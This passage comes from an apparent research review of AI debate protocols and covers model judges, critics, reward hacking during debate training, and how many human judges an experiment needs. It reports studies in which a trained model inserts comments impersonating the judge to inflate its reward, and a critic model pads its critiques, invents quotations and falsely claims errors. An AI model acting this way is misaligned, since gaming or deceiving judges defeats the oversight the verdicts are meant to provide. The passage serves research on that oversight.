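These results are a warning for any protocol that aims at agreement, but they do not count against the concluding rule. Being outnumbered does not mean that a panel member has failed to defend their position, though a requirement to agree gives them a reason to concede as if they had. A staged dialogue should therefore let the debaters finish in disagreement and record what divides them. The judges should give their verdicts separately and vote. The test's designer should report accuracy separately for dialogues that end in agreement and those that do not, since some models in the disagreement resolution experiments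 conceded right answers as readily as wrong ones.

Plain debate with several judges voting is another alternative to the staged dialogue. If a staged dialogue takes a judge three times as long as a plain debate, the designer could use the same total judging time to have three judges read a plain debate and vote.

### What model judges need from a critic

Debate was much less reliable with single model judges. In the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and four other large models showed no significant change. The large models already knew most of the answers, so a well-argued false statement could hurt their judgments more than a true one could help. Model judges' results are therefore a poor guide to how people would do, and the designer has to test both kinds of judge.

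*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, gives a more specific account of when model judges benefit. A critic comments on a proposer's solution to a programming or logic problem before the weaker judge rules on it. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge's score is the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

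| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The third gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, mainly because consultancy improved. Adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the critic contributed something beyond extra computation.

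The researchers found two conditions for a gain. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims itself. The gpt-oss judge did not meet the second condition. When its verdict was right, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of the consultancies the researchers reviewed, but in only 16–31% of the cases with a critic, where it tended to summarise the critic's claims. Because the researchers tested only five pairs of models, the two conditions are at most a well-supported hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, published by the same researchers in June (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added a mathematics task and instead described the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

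Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. This is a problem for a four-stage protocol, because one solution followed by one objection may provide most of the benefit with much less dialogue. The designer should add that short exchange to the baselines. Before paying human participants, the designer should also check that the reviewer is better than the judge at spotting faulty scripts, and tell the judge to treat each objection as a claim to check.

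### When the verdict becomes a reward

A protocol that works well for answering questions can fail when developers use it to train models. In training, every verdict makes the winning kind of argument more common, so a trick that fools the judge once in a hundred debates can become the usual way to argue. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first work to report more accurate judges after training models to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) then examined whether debate prevents reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses a model's verdicts as the reward. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who answered competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who attacked her solutions. A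 weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

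The experiment also shows that training can override rules that exist only as instructions. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, since his reward depended on Alice losing. He behaved the same way under a prompt that told him to make the strongest case against her. In a staged dialogue, an instruction to concede would probably fare no better unless the model was also rewarded for conceding that an answer is correct. Preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than training without Bob, so designing such a reward may be difficult.

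Bob also exploited the judge's weaknesses. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Against a judge that could not reason step by step, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. These moves break the standpoint rule, and a program could catch the false quotations.

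Letting Alice reply to Bob improved the weaker judge's verdicts and her own accuracy, even though her replies relied on capital letters and accusations, but it brought no advantage with the standard judge. A stage that adds nothing when people answer questions may therefore still help in training, and designers should test it there before dropping it. More structure does not always help, either. When Kenton and colleagues had Alice set out her solutions in short numbered steps, without a critic, her accuracy peaked lower and soon declined.

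All of this concerns mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to detect on problems without such answers.

The research group Arcadia Alignment has tried a cheaper imitation of training. It samples many solutions, critiques and replies, then picks those that score best with the judge, as a trained debater would learn to do. On a set of programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further. On formal mathematical proofs, however, the reply lowered accuracy. With 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and 20 replies to each critique, the method costs about $500 per question, so it suits a trial of a few dozen questions. A staged protocol that fails this trial is not worth training on, but one that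 passes could still fail in training, which can produce tricks that sampling never finds.

### How many judges the experiment needs

Suppose plain debate gives 57.6% accuracy, as in October, and a staged dialogue would give 65.6%. This improvement of 8 points is about half of what debate added to the judges' first answers. To detect it, the designer needs n judges in each group, where

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

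Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the protocols are equally good, and z₂ = 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.244 + 0.226) / 0.08² ≈ 575.

The experiment therefore needs about 575 judges per group, or 1,150 for the main comparison. The October groups had 92 and 80 judges. Groups of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 21 points or more, which is more than anyone should expect from adding stages to a debate that already works. Detecting an improvement of 4 points would take about 2,350 judges per group.

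Two adjustments to the estimate of 575 judges partly offset each other. In the October debates, a judge's first and last answers had a correlation of about 0.54, so accounting for the first answer would reduce the number needed by 0.54², or 29%, to about 410. But judges who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. If 575 judges share 100 debates and their errors have a correlation of 0.04, the highest value the October researchers found among model judges, this adjustment alone raises the number needed by 19%, to about 685. With both adjustments it is about 485, so 575 leaves some margin.

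The researchers recruited about 690 people to obtain 507 usable responses, so a designer should allow for similar losses and recruit about 780 people per group. The researchers paid debate judges about £17 an hour. At that rate, if a session lasted half an hour, two groups would cost about £13,000 before fees, which a research team could afford.

Testing the stages by removing one at a time would require far more judges. If three stages each contributed a third of the 8 points, detecting the loss of any one would take about 5,000 judges per group. The designer should therefore compare the complete dialogue with plain debate first. If the complete dialogue wins, tests with model judges can show which stage seems to matter most, and human judges then need to judge only the version without that stage.
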